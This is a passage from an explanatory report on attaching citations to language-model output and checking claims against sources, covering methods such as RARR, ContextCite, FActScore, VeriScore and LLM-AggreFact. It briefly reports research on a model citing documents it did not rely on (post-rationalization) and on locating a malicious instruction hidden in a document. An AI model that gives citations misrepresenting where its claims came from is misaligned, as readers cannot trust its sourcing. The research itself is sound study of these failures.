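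Scanned PDFs are another problem because the feature can cite only text it can extract. Many signed contracts exist only as scans, so somebody has to convert them to text first. If the conversion turns 45 days into 46, the feature will quote the converted text and repeat the error.

Developers can build this themselves, but Thomson Reuters, which sells the legal assistant CoCounsel, told Anthropic that its own version was hard to build and maintain.

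### Finding evidence afterwards

Text that a model wrote without any documents can still receive citations. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a system that researches finished text and revises it, much as a fact-checker would:

1. A language model reads the passage and writes questions about everything in it that needs evidence.
2. Google Search returns five pages for each question, and a ranking model picks the most relevant extract of four sentences.
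3. The language model works out what answer the passage implies and what answer the extract implies, and compares them.
4. If they disagree, the model edits the passage to match the extract and changes as little else as possible.

The user receives the revised passage and up to five extracts. In one test, a passage stated that an Indian pay commission had submitted its report in 2016. The system found an extract that gave the date as November 19, 2015, and changed only the year.

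Gao and colleagues measured both how much of the result had support and how much of the original it preserved. If they had measured only support, a system could have scored 100% by replacing the passage with any document it found. An older editing system did something similar when it cut the pay commission passage down to one supported sentence. On answers to factual questions, RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4% and preserved the intent of 90% of the passages. The older system reached 48.3% but preserved the intent of only 16%.

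After RARR revised the text, more than half of the sentences still lacked full support, partly because RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. It can also make true text false. One passage correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC, but RARR found a page about reruns on MeTV and changed the network to MeTV. In another case, it corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but left in place the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand, an error that a reader checking only the edited words would miss.

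How a system phrases its search affects what it finds. When Gao and colleagues used the generated sentences themselves as searches, a sentence naming California as the top peach producer turned up an article supporting it. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" turned up a newer article, in which South Carolina had overtaken California.

Newer systems combine the two approaches. *Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) describes a report writer that cites while it writes, then splits each paragraph into claims, checks them against the cited documents, and corrects or removes the unsupported ones. Its citation recall, the share of claims supported by their citations, was up to 2.3 times that of rival systems. The system first checks each claim against a summary of the cited document and turns to the full text only if the summary doesn't seem to support the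 claim, so an error in the summary could go unnoticed.

### Which order works better

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) reports figures for systems that attach sources in different ways. In one, GPT-4 first collected quotations from the sources, then wrote a condensed answer from them and matched each sentence to the quotations. In another, GPT-4 answered without sources, and a Google tool then looked for citations.

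When the system chose its quotations before writing, 23 of 998 sampled citations (2%) supported nothing in their sentence, compared with 34 of 193 (18%) when it searched for sources after writing. The gap was wider for sentences that their citations did not fully support, which made up 115 of 776 (15%) with the first method and 520 of 920 (57%) with the second.

These systems differ in more than the order. When the citations came later, GPT-4 was answering from memory, so some of its claims may have had no supporting document to find. The search was also at fault, because in about two-thirds of its bad citations, the source shared keywords with the sentence but didn't support it. Tools that test one source at a time can also miss claims that need two. If one document names a person's mother and another names the mother's father, only both together support a claim about the person's grandfather.

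Onweller and colleagues report that in 2025 Saxena and colleagues compared adding citations during writing with adding them afterward, and found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness. Such a trade-off could arise because a tool that accepts loose matches between text and source can put a citation on nearly every sentence, but more of those citations will be wrong. Requiring closer matches will leave more sentences uncited.

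Systems also differ in how many questions they answer, because one that writes only from sources has to decline when its search fails. Worledge and colleagues found that their quotation-first systems declined 44 of 300 questions when they had to search the web for sources, while the system that answered from memory declined 4. With documents known to contain the answer, the quotation-first systems declined none and the other system declined 28. Someone who already has the right document, such as a contract, therefore seems to lose little by having the system write from it.

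### Supporting a claim and causing it

All the methods so far look for text that supports a claim. Developers may instead want to know which text led the model to write it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. For claim (b), a search for supporting text should find nothing, because nothing in the contract sets interest at 1.5% a year, but contributive attribution would probably find the clause with the monthly rate, which the model misread.

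ContextCite finds causes by removing text and watching the answer change. It deletes a random selection of sentences from the documents and computes how likely the model would now be to write the same statement. It repeats this with other selections, 32 times or more, and fits a simple formula to the results:

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

Here *f*(*v*) is the probability of the original statement, *b* is a constant, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is in the input and 0 if not. The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. The left side is the log odds, which, unlike a probability, can go below 0 or above 1. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, since only a few sentences usually account for a statement. That is why 32 runs could be enough for an input of 98 sentences.

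Suppose the model gives "45 days" a probability of 95% whenever the payment clause is present and 30% whenever it is absent, regardless of what else is missing. The log odds are 2.9 with the clause and −0.8 without it, so the clause gets a weight of about 3.8 and every other sentence gets zero. If the probability stayed near 95% whatever the software removed, all the weights would be close to zero, and the model would probably be answering from memory.

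Removing sentences one at a time is simpler, but it fails when a contract gives the same term twice, because deleting either clause alone changes little while the other remains. Removing a random selection of sentences deletes both clauses about a quarter of the time. In tests with two small open models on three datasets, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite matched or beat one-at-a-time removal and the other methods they tried.

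The scores are mainly useful for diagnosis. ContextCite ranked a malicious instruction hidden in a document as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. The scores can also help a model check its own answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a model judged the correctness of its answers better when it saw only the top-scoring sentences than when it saw all the sentences. But a high score alone doesn't mean a sentence supports the claim. The method also needs many extra runs of the model and access to its probabilities, which customers of a closed product may not have.

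### Citations as justification after the fact

A model that cites while it writes may still answer from memory and then pick a passage that looks right. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful only if the document was in the model's input, supports the statement and causally affected it. This is stricter than the definition given earlier, which requires only support. By their standard, citations that a system adds in a separate later step are unfaithful by design.

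Their experiment used Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents. They asked it real Google queries and noted short phrases that it gave a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added each phrase to the end of a different document and asked again. A phrase on its own is not evidence for an answer, so a model citing properly should have ignored it.

When the model repeated the phrase in a rerun, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had earlier cited it for something else. This is good evidence that the model sometimes matches words instead of checking for support. Its instructions may have encouraged this, since they told it to write an answer without citations before writing one with them.

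Wallat and colleagues say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their experiment does not support so broad a claim. The 57% is the share of altered documents of one type that the model cited, not a share of the citations in ordinary answers. The model may also have relied on the original document and cited the altered one as well. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and that altering the input might change how the model reaches its answer. Abbas and colleagues measured the problem more directly by changing facts in the passages, and found a much smaller share.

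### From quotation to paraphrase

The wording of a sentence also affects how easily readers can check it. Worledge and colleagues compared five styles, which they call operating points, ranging from search results to free writing. GPT-4 produced the last three by rewriting the quoted answers.

| Style | What the system may do | Average length in words | Sentences without full support |
|---|---|---|---|
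| Extractive | List passages from the sources | 236 | Not applicable |
| Quoted | Join exact quotations with a few linking words | 57 | 10% |
| Paraphrased | Reword the quotations but keep all their information | 60 | 11% |
| Entailed | Condense the quotations and draw conclusions from them | 33 | 15% |
| Abstractive | Add information that is not in the quotations | 38 | 24% |

Worledge and colleagues recruited 31 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge answers to 480 questions. The questions included ordinary Google searches, requests to explain something to a third-grader, puzzles that required combining several documents, and medical queries. Besides the five styles, the participants judged Google's Gemini and the GPT-4 system whose citations were added afterwards. They rated how useful each answer seemed, and software timed how long they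 took to decide whether the citations fully supported each sentence. To allow for differences in reading speed, the researchers divided each person's times by that person's average for quoted answers.

Answers seemed more useful as their wording moved further from direct quotation, but they also took longer to check. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer than quoted ones, and sentences from the GPT-4 system that added citations afterward took up to three times as long. The reported gain in usefulness, as much as 200%, is hard to interpret. Participants scored answers from 1 to 3, so an average could rise by 200% only if every score rose from 1 to 3, and the figure presumably comes from a rescaled score. Participants also rated only how useful an answer seemed, because they often could not tell whether it was correct.

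Quotations saved participants time partly because the instructions told them to trust that every quotation was exact, so they only had to check that it was not out of context. If the software didn't enforce exact quotation, readers would also have to compare the wording and would save less time.

Even exact quotations can mislead. One answer quoted a web page for the claim that property is a legal right in India but not a fundamental one. On the page, the quoted words were one of the statements in a multiple-choice question that asked which statements were correct.

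Paraphrase seems a poor compromise for most business writing because it was slower to check than quotation and no shorter. It helped when the reader needed simpler words. Condensing the answer helped more, especially on questions that required a conclusion. For a question about whether two films had directors from the same country, the quoted answer gave four facts about the films and directors without answering the question. The condensed answer began with "No" and gave the two nationalities in one sentence.

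### Choosing a method for the task

Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation for high-stakes work when the sources are already well worded, such as finding passages for a lawyer. When such work requires new wording, such as turning a conversation with a patient into a clinical note, they recommend paraphrased or condensed text that an expert verifies. The table extends this reasoning to the other methods.

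| Task | Suitable method | What somebody still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting amounts, dates and notice periods from contracts | Structured citations, with each clause displayed beside the value | That the clause supports the value and no amendment overrides it |
| Finding passages for a lawyer or doctor to read | Direct quotation | The text around each quotation |
| Explaining a medical record in plain language | Condensed text written from quotations chosen first | Every sentence, by an expert |
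| Adding sources to a finished draft | Searching for evidence afterwards and revising | Each edit, the sentences that depend on it, and claims with no evidence |
| Working out why a system made an error | Removing passages and watching the answer change | Whether the influential passages support the claim |
| Brainstorming names or slogans | Free writing without citations | Any factual claim that somebody decides to use |

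A single document can mix these methods. Worledge and colleagues suggest quoting the most important information and writing the rest more freely, as journalists do. A contract summary could quote the interest clause and condense the less important clauses.

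## Checking an answer against sources, claim by claim

However a system attaches its sources, someone still has to check that they support the text. A single verdict on a long answer is little help, because the answer usually mixes right and wrong statements. Researchers therefore judge each claim separately and then combine the verdicts, often using software for most of the process.

Suppose a system writes this about the supply contract: "The agreement is good for both sides. It lets either of them leave on 60 days' notice and charges 1.5% a month on late payments." Checking it takes six steps:

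1. Split the text into claims. This one has three, about the agreement's merits, the notice period and the interest rate.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. "It lets either of them leave" becomes "The supply contract lets either party leave on 60 days' notice."
3. Drop what nobody can check. That the agreement is good for both sides is an opinion.
4. Find evidence, such as a clause in the contract or, for a claim about the wider world, an encyclopedia article or web page.
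5. Judge whether the evidence supports each remaining claim.
6. Add up the verdicts. Both remaining claims pass, so the answer scores 100%.

Each step involves choices, and different choices can give the same answer a very different score.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The basic method comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three commercial systems for short biographies of 183 people and split each biography into atomic facts, meaning short statements with one piece of information each. Freelancers then checked every fact against Wikipedia. For an answer *y* with a list of facts *A*, and a source *C*, the score is

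$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

𝟙 equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't, so *f*(*y*) is the share of supported facts. A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the questions it answers. Because questions it declines don't count, a model can raise its score by declining questions about people it would describe less accurately.

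Min and colleagues checked individual facts rather than whole sentences because a sentence in ChatGPT's biographies held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The formula assumes that whether a fact is supported is never debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Those assumptions are reasonable for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but the second fails for a contract summary, where some errors matter far more than others.

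Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers automated it. A language model splits the text into facts, a search program fetches Wikipedia passages, and a second model uses them to label each fact true or false. The abstract gives an error rate of less than 2%, meaning the automated score came within two percentage points of the human one, but this holds only when the best version of the automated check is used for each system. One version came within 1.4 points for OpenAI's InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but scored the search product Perplexity 9.9 points too low.

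A checker can also get the total right while misjudging individual facts. If it wrongly passes ten facts and wrongly fails ten others, the total is still exactly right. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual facts better but sometimes gave a worse total, because it mostly erred in one direction, by passing unsupported facts. Comparing two models and finding which sentences to fix may therefore require different checkers.

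SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that it could cover more topics. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), it reused FActScore's instructions for splitting text and added two steps. The first rewrites vague references, such as "his" in "His notable film credits include The Game." FActScore could leave that claim as it was because it checked every claim against the same person's Wikipedia page, but a search query has to name him. The second step is meant to drop claims that are irrelevant to the question, but it seems to drop relevant ones too. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of those removed were relevant.

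Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims, which they define as claims that describe a single event or state, with whatever details of time and place a reader needs to identify it. A model works through the text one sentence at a time and also sees up to three sentences before and one after, so it can replace pronouns with what they refer to. It skips advice, fiction and opinions. Three raters compared the resulting lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. The raters complained that SAFE had extracted statements such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number".

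SAFE and VeriScore also reward a system for saying more. If an answer has |*C*| claims, of which *S* are supported, then

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*P* is precision, the share of claims that are supported. *R* is recall, which measures whether the answer says enough, and *K* is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for it. (An answer with no supported claims scores zero.)

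Suppose *K* is 20. A short answer with eight claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%, so it scores 57%. A longer answer with 30 claims, 21 of them supported, scores 82% despite its nine unsupported claims. This score might be a fair way to rank encyclopedia articles, but a customer who wants an error rate for contract summaries should ask for precision alone.

The choice of *K* can matter more than the choice of model. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on SAFE with *K* set to 64 and 66.4 with *K* set to 178. VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 but sets *K* to the median number of supported claims. That number is usually lower, which makes full recall easier to reach, so two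 VeriScore results may not be comparable.

### How splitting changes the score

SAFE split one sentence about a museum on St Helena into four claims: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. The sentence scores four points instead of one if it is true, and even if the museum is only ordinary, the first two claims still pass.

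The same thing can happen with the earlier contract answer, where the contract supported two of four claims. Claim (b), that late interest is 1.5% a year, failed because the contract sets a monthly rate. A program that splits answers into smaller claims might turn claim (b) into three: the contract charges late interest, the rate is 1.5%, and the rate is annual. The first two pass, so the same answer's faithfulness rises from 50% to 67% (four of six claims).

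Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also remove the part that most needs checking. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without finding any evidence that one led to the other. Business claims such as "sales fell because of the price increase" have the same structure, and the stated cause may be what a reader acts on.

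Splitting sentences into separate facts is popular, but it is not clear that it makes the verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) tested several checkers on whole sentences and on the same sentences split into two to four facts. Splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% but lowered that of the researchers' own best checker from 74.7% to 73.3%. It also multiplied the cost by two to four. Rewriting claims to stand alone didn't help either, possibly because the checker already had the right document and could infer what words like "it" referred to. Tang and colleagues still think rewriting is necessary when a system must search for the document.

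Splitting a sentence into claims does at least show which part the source doesn't support. A reviewer who learns that "annual" is the unsupported word in claim (b) can correct it at once.

### What search results leave out

VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and reads the titles and short extracts of up to ten results, without opening the pages. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims using this material. It supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and was inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so a reader who takes "unsupported" to mean "false" would greatly overestimate the number of errors.

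Most of the claims that the snippets failed to support connect two things. For example, one claim said that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. No snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and the era, so the claim failed, though nothing contradicted it. Claims about a person's achievements or a broad trend often need evidence from several documents.

Song and colleagues read the full web pages for 15 inconclusive claims, but this settled only one. A notice at the bottom of a page confirmed that Google maintains the software Angular. Two claims were too vague to check. Further searching for the remaining 12 found weak evidence against one and nothing decisive on the rest.

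Curated evidence seems to help models check claims more than web search or advanced reasoning does. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study led by Matthew DeVerna in which leading models judged claims poorly even with both, and improved mainly when given curated evidence. Someone checking a summary of a contract already has the evidence they need, which is the contract itself.

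### Entailment models and small trained checkers

A checker is a program or model that judges whether a source supports a claim. Many early checkers were entailment models, which researchers train on pairs of texts labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. These texts are often short, and Tang and colleagues found that such models did badly on text from current systems, where support for one claim may be spread over several sentences. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 61.0% on their benchmark, where random guessing would score 50%.

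GPT-4 wrote new training examples, designed to require information from more than one sentence. It first wrote two sentences that supported a fact only when read together. For instance, "invoices are payable 45 days after receipt" and "the invoice arrived on March 1" together support "payment is due on April 15". It then wrote a document containing both sentences, as a supported example, and another with one of them missing, as an unsupported example. Because the two documents differ so little, a model has to learn to look for every piece of evidence.

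About 14,000 such examples, plus 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, were enough to train a model with 770 million parameters that scored 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the benchmark's 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. This makes it affordable to check every sentence a product writes. The small model returns a score without an explanation, however, so a reviewer can't see why it rejected a claim. (Vectara's much-quoted error rates for summaries also come from a trained checker, which has its critics.)

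### Large models as judges, and panels

A general-purpose model needs no special training to check a claim against a source. The user gives it the document and the claim and asks whether the document supports the claim. HALLUHARD, the benchmark that requires citations, uses this kind of judge.

Such judges have biases that depend on the question. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, asked GPT-4o which of two explanations of a credit card recommendation was more useful. It chose the first one in 83% of calls, and tended to choose explanations written without the detailed evidence. GPT-4o had no access to that evidence, so the result is a reason for caution about asking a model to pick the better of two texts, but doesn't show how well it would compare a claim with a document.

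Combining several models can reduce the effect of one model's mistakes if they don't all make the same ones. Leading models do seem to differ. *Beyond Benchmarks*, from the fact-checking company Lenz, reports that five of them failed to agree on 63% of about 1,000 claims submitted by users. The models had to choose from five grades between true and false, which made exact agreement harder.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes two recent ways of combining models. RAIM, by Onofri and Di Pietro, combines the answers of ten small open models. It was about 2.9 points less accurate than a leading model but cost about 1/64 as much. Jev-as-a-Judge, by Do Rosario and Atef, sends a claim to an expensive model only when a cheap one has low confidence. The savings depended on how many claims it sent on, and the cheap model's confidence was not a particularly useful guide to which claims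 to send.

### Fixed rules

Ordinary software can check some things more reliably than a language model. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 is asked to check the number of words in a text, it tends to estimate, whereas a short program would count them. Software is also well suited to checking invoice numbers, case citations and amounts of money, which either match a record or don't.

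Gupta's system shows what rules can do and where they fail. Software calculates the best credit cards for a customer, and a language model writes the explanation. For each claim, the model must also list the evidence, names and numbers it used. Four rules then check that list:

- Each piece of evidence exists.
- Each name is on an approved list.
- Each number exactly matches one in the data.
- The evidence is of the right type, so that a claim justifying a card's fee, for example, cites the calculation of whether the fee pays for itself.

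The rules rejected 80.3% of the claims from GPT-4o-mini and 47.9% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are not hallucination rates, because most rejections were for citing the wrong type of evidence, and some were for writing 2400.0 where the data had 2400.00. On four items in a small human study, all three raters accepted values that the rules had rejected mainly for formatting differences like this. The rules can also miss real errors because they check only the list, so an invented figure passes if the model puts it in its text but leaves it off the list.

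Rules based on the text itself have trouble too. One rule in Hobbs and Hinson's checker compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In their test, it wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and correctly rejected 29 unsupported ones. Supported claims were far more common, so the rule rejected just under 0.5% of each kind and helped about as much as it hurt. A number can differ from the source for good reasons, such as the writer rounding it or adding two figures together.

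### Translation into formal logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a stricter check. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the product uses formal logic to compare a response with policies the customer defines, and explains why the response is correct or incorrect. *VERAFI* (2025), which applies the same approach to finance, describes how a language model translates written rules into SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers, which are programs that check whether a set of statements can all be true at once.

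Suppose a policy requires a party to give at least 60 days' notice to leave. The translated rule would require the notice period to be 60 days or more. If a chatbot tells a customer that 30 days is enough, the solver finds that this contradicts the rule. Unlike a language model, the solver will reach the same result every time. But it works from the translation, so if the language model wrote 16 days instead of 60, the solver would check answers against the wrong rule. The method also works much better for rules with definite conditions, such as refund terms, than for narrative reports.

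In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertised "up to 99% accuracy" for the product. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) was more specific, claiming "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the vendor's own figure, and "up to" makes it a best case. Taken literally, the 2025 wording covers only the recognition of correct responses, and a checker could recognize 99% of those while missing many incorrect ones. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer defines the policy.

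Even a perfect translation into logic would not catch every misleading statement. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people routinely infer more from a sentence than logically follows from it. For example, if a customer paid every invoice late, "the customer paid some invoices late" is logically true, but most readers would take it to mean that the customer paid others on time. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to look for such cases because the models tend to make the same inferences as people.

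### How accurate checkers are

The main public test of checkers is LLM-AggreFact. Tang and colleagues built it from ten existing datasets, and it now includes eleven. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, each item has one or more documents, a claim, and a label for whether the documents support the claim. People assigned the labels. The test set has 29,320 claims, of which 22,832 are supported.

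Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. In the largest dataset, 92% of the claims are supported, so a checker that passed everything would be 92% accurate. The benchmark therefore uses balanced accuracy:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

*TP* is the number of supported claims the checker accepts, and *FN* is the number it rejects. *TN* is the number of unsupported claims it rejects, and *FP* is the number it accepts. A checker that accepts every claim gets 100% of the supported claims right and 0% of the unsupported ones, so it scores 50%. The final score is the average over the eleven datasets, with each counted equally whether it has 358 claims or 16,371.

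In November 2026 the best published averages were 79.51%, for Hobbs and Hinson's GauntletScore, and 79.45%, for nimble-v4-max, the top model on the public leaderboard. The 0.06-point difference is not meaningful, because one of the datasets has only 57 unsupported claims, and catching one more of them would raise a system's average by 0.08 points.

Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, and they keep its code and the identities of its component models secret. As precautions, they froze the system before the test, ran every test claim once and published the system's verdicts. Anyone can recompute the score from those verdicts, but nobody outside the company can rerun the system. The test labels are also public, so they may have been in the training data of any of the leading models.

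Scores vary a lot between datasets. GauntletScore reached 90.6% on REVEAL but 60.0% on ExpertQA, which consists of answers to questions written by experts. Six leading systems scored between 59.0% and 60.6% on ExpertQA, not much better than guessing. Such similar scores from different systems could be due to difficult material, inconsistent labels or documents that don't settle the question, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Whatever the cause, a company checking specialist writing should test a checker on its own documents before relying on an average of 79.5%.

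GauntletScore checks every claim with two fast commercial models and also uses a slower leading model unless both rate the claim as supported with high confidence. It counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. Hobbs and Hinson compared it with its three components on a sample of 2,992 claims and found that they made different kinds of mistake.

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
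|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Fast model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Slower leading model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The two fast models kept about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones. To see what this means in use, suppose a company runs such a model on 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. It catches about 33 of these and misses 17. It also rejects about 105 of the 950 supported claims, so only about one rejection in four is a real error. Someone who took the share of rejected claims as the error rate would report 14% when the true rate is 5%. (It is possible to correct for this if the checker's own error rates are known.)

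Hobbs and Hinson think false alarms are harmful because they waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker. That seems right for routine documents, but for a drug label or a merger agreement, most companies would accept many false alarms to avoid missing an error.

GauntletScore's largest gain came on long news articles with summaries of several sentences, where it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims and fast model A caught 21. In eight of the 15 cases that only GauntletScore got right, it succeeded by checking the summary one sentence at a time. So splitting probably helps when the text is long and mostly right, though it made little difference on the single sentences that Tang and colleagues tested.

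### Whether a checker uses the evidence

A checker that is itself a language model can answer from memory rather than from the evidence it is given. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They had the checker judge a claim and list the sentences it had relied on, then removed those sentences and asked again. A checker that depended on them should now answer that there is not enough information.

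Many didn't. The table gives results on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The last column compares how often the checker gave the original correct verdict before and after the deletion.

| Checker | Correct verdicts with all the evidence | Share of that accuracy left after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% |
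| Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary extra training | 96% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on examples with the evidence removed | 96% | 1% |

Ordinary training on claims and their evidence made the checker more accurate but far less dependent on the document. The training data included no examples with the evidence missing, so the checker never learned to respond to its absence. Adding such examples almost eliminated the problem with no real loss of accuracy.

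Some of the persistence may be justified, because a second sentence in the document can support the claim. The models are also small or fairly old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a checker with this weakness would be a poor choice for checking claims about contracts with unusual terms, because it could make the same mistake from memory as the writer and accept the claim.

### How the test conditions change a checker's score

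In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same claims under different conditions. The claims came from AI answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Each model had to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three labels equal weight.

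The models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when they received only the passage that settled the claim. When they received extracts from up to ten pages and had to find the relevant one, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. The two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, chose well among the pages, but most of the four smaller open models did not. A vendor that tests its checker on short, preselected passages could therefore report a higher score than customers with long documents would get.

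The smaller models also did much worse when given the question and the whole answer along with the claim, while the commercial models were much less affected. One of the smaller models, LLM-jp-4, labeled 54% of claims as supported when given the claim and the passage, and 93% when given the full answer too. It was instructed to use the answer only to work out what the claim referred to, but it apparently treated the answer as evidence. This is a good reason to rewrite claims so they stand alone and hide the rest of the answer from the checker, even if rewriting by itself doesn't improve accuracy.

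An average can also hide poor performance on the claims that matter most. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and all six models judged these less accurately than the supporting details. Claude Sonnet 5, the most accurate of the six overall, judged 77% of the details correctly but 67% of the direct answers.

Niwa and colleagues also recorded the date for which each label was correct, because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time. Telling the models this date changed some of their scores noticeably and left others almost the same. For a contract, the equivalent is to tell the checker which amendments were in force on the relevant date.

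### When people disagree

The scores above use human labels as the correct answers, but people don't always agree on the labels. In Min and colleagues' study, two people labeled a tenth of the data independently and agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% of those from ChatGPT and 88% of those from Perplexity. Of 30 Perplexity facts marked as unsupported, three were mislabeled. Song and colleagues had three people judge the same 50 claims, and all three agreed on 82%.

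Song and colleagues traced the disagreements to four causes. Sometimes a person made a mistake, such as misreading a name. Some claims were too long and complicated to judge easily, and some had only indirect evidence, so one person saw the connection and another missed it. In the remaining cases, people read the wording differently, for example when a claim said "can" and the source said "could".

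More careful checking will reduce simple mistakes, but it won't settle what an ambiguous claim means. One of Song and colleagues' examples is the claim that "a systematic review" on nicotine appeared in a certain journal in 2019. A lenient checker might accept any matching review, while a strict one would object that nobody can tell which review is meant. Similarly, a business document could use "the supplier must respond promptly" where the contract specifies "within five working days". It is often best to send such a sentence back to be rewritten, since a reader will have the same difficulty as the checker.

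If a claim still needs a single verdict, someone has to decide how to combine conflicting labels. Niwa and colleagues had three professionals judge each claim. They kept a verdict based on evidence for or against the claim even if only one professional had found any. They used a majority vote only when the professionals disagreed about whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. This is sensible when people search for evidence, because one person may find a page that the others missed. It would be riskier for a contract, where everyone reads the same few pages and a lone "supported" is more likely to be a misreading.

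How undecided claims are counted can make an even bigger difference. In their final labels, Niwa and colleagues marked 929 claims as supported, 250 as refuted and 559 as lacking enough information. The error rate is 21% if the undecided claims are left out and 47% if they count as errors.

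## Measuring whether citations support the text

The methods above compare a claim with whatever evidence the checker has. A reader who follows a citation sees only the source it leads to, so a test of citations has to compare each statement with its own cited sources and ignore everything else. Researchers usually report two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements that their own citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to:

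$$\text{Citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements fully supported by their own citations}}{\text{statements that need a citation}}$$

$$\text{Citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

In the contract summary, all four claims describe the outside world, so all four need a citation. Only claim (a) is fully supported by its own citation, so recall is 1/4, or 25%. The answer has three citations, on (a), (b) and (c), and only the first supports its claim, so precision is 1/3, or 33%. The same answer scored 50% for faithfulness, which does not depend on where the citations point.

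A system can change either score without helping the reader much. If it deleted the citations on (b) and (c), precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 25%. If it cited both documents for every claim, recall would rise to 50%, because the citations for (c) would now include the right source, but precision would fall to 25% (two of eight). Some studies report the harmonic mean of the two scores, called F1, which is 29% for the original answer. A commitment should state both precision and recall, because readers can't tell from a low F1 whether citations are missing or wrong.

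### Statements with several sources

Suppose the amended contract now has a 30-day payment term, and a system writes, "Invoices are payable within 30 days, and either side may leave on 60 days' notice." It cites the amendment for the first half and the original contract for the second. The two documents support the whole sentence only together, so it would be unreasonable to mark both citations wrong.

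Liu and colleagues, who defined the two scores in their study of search engines, therefore had raters judge whether each citation gives full, partial or no support. Precision is then

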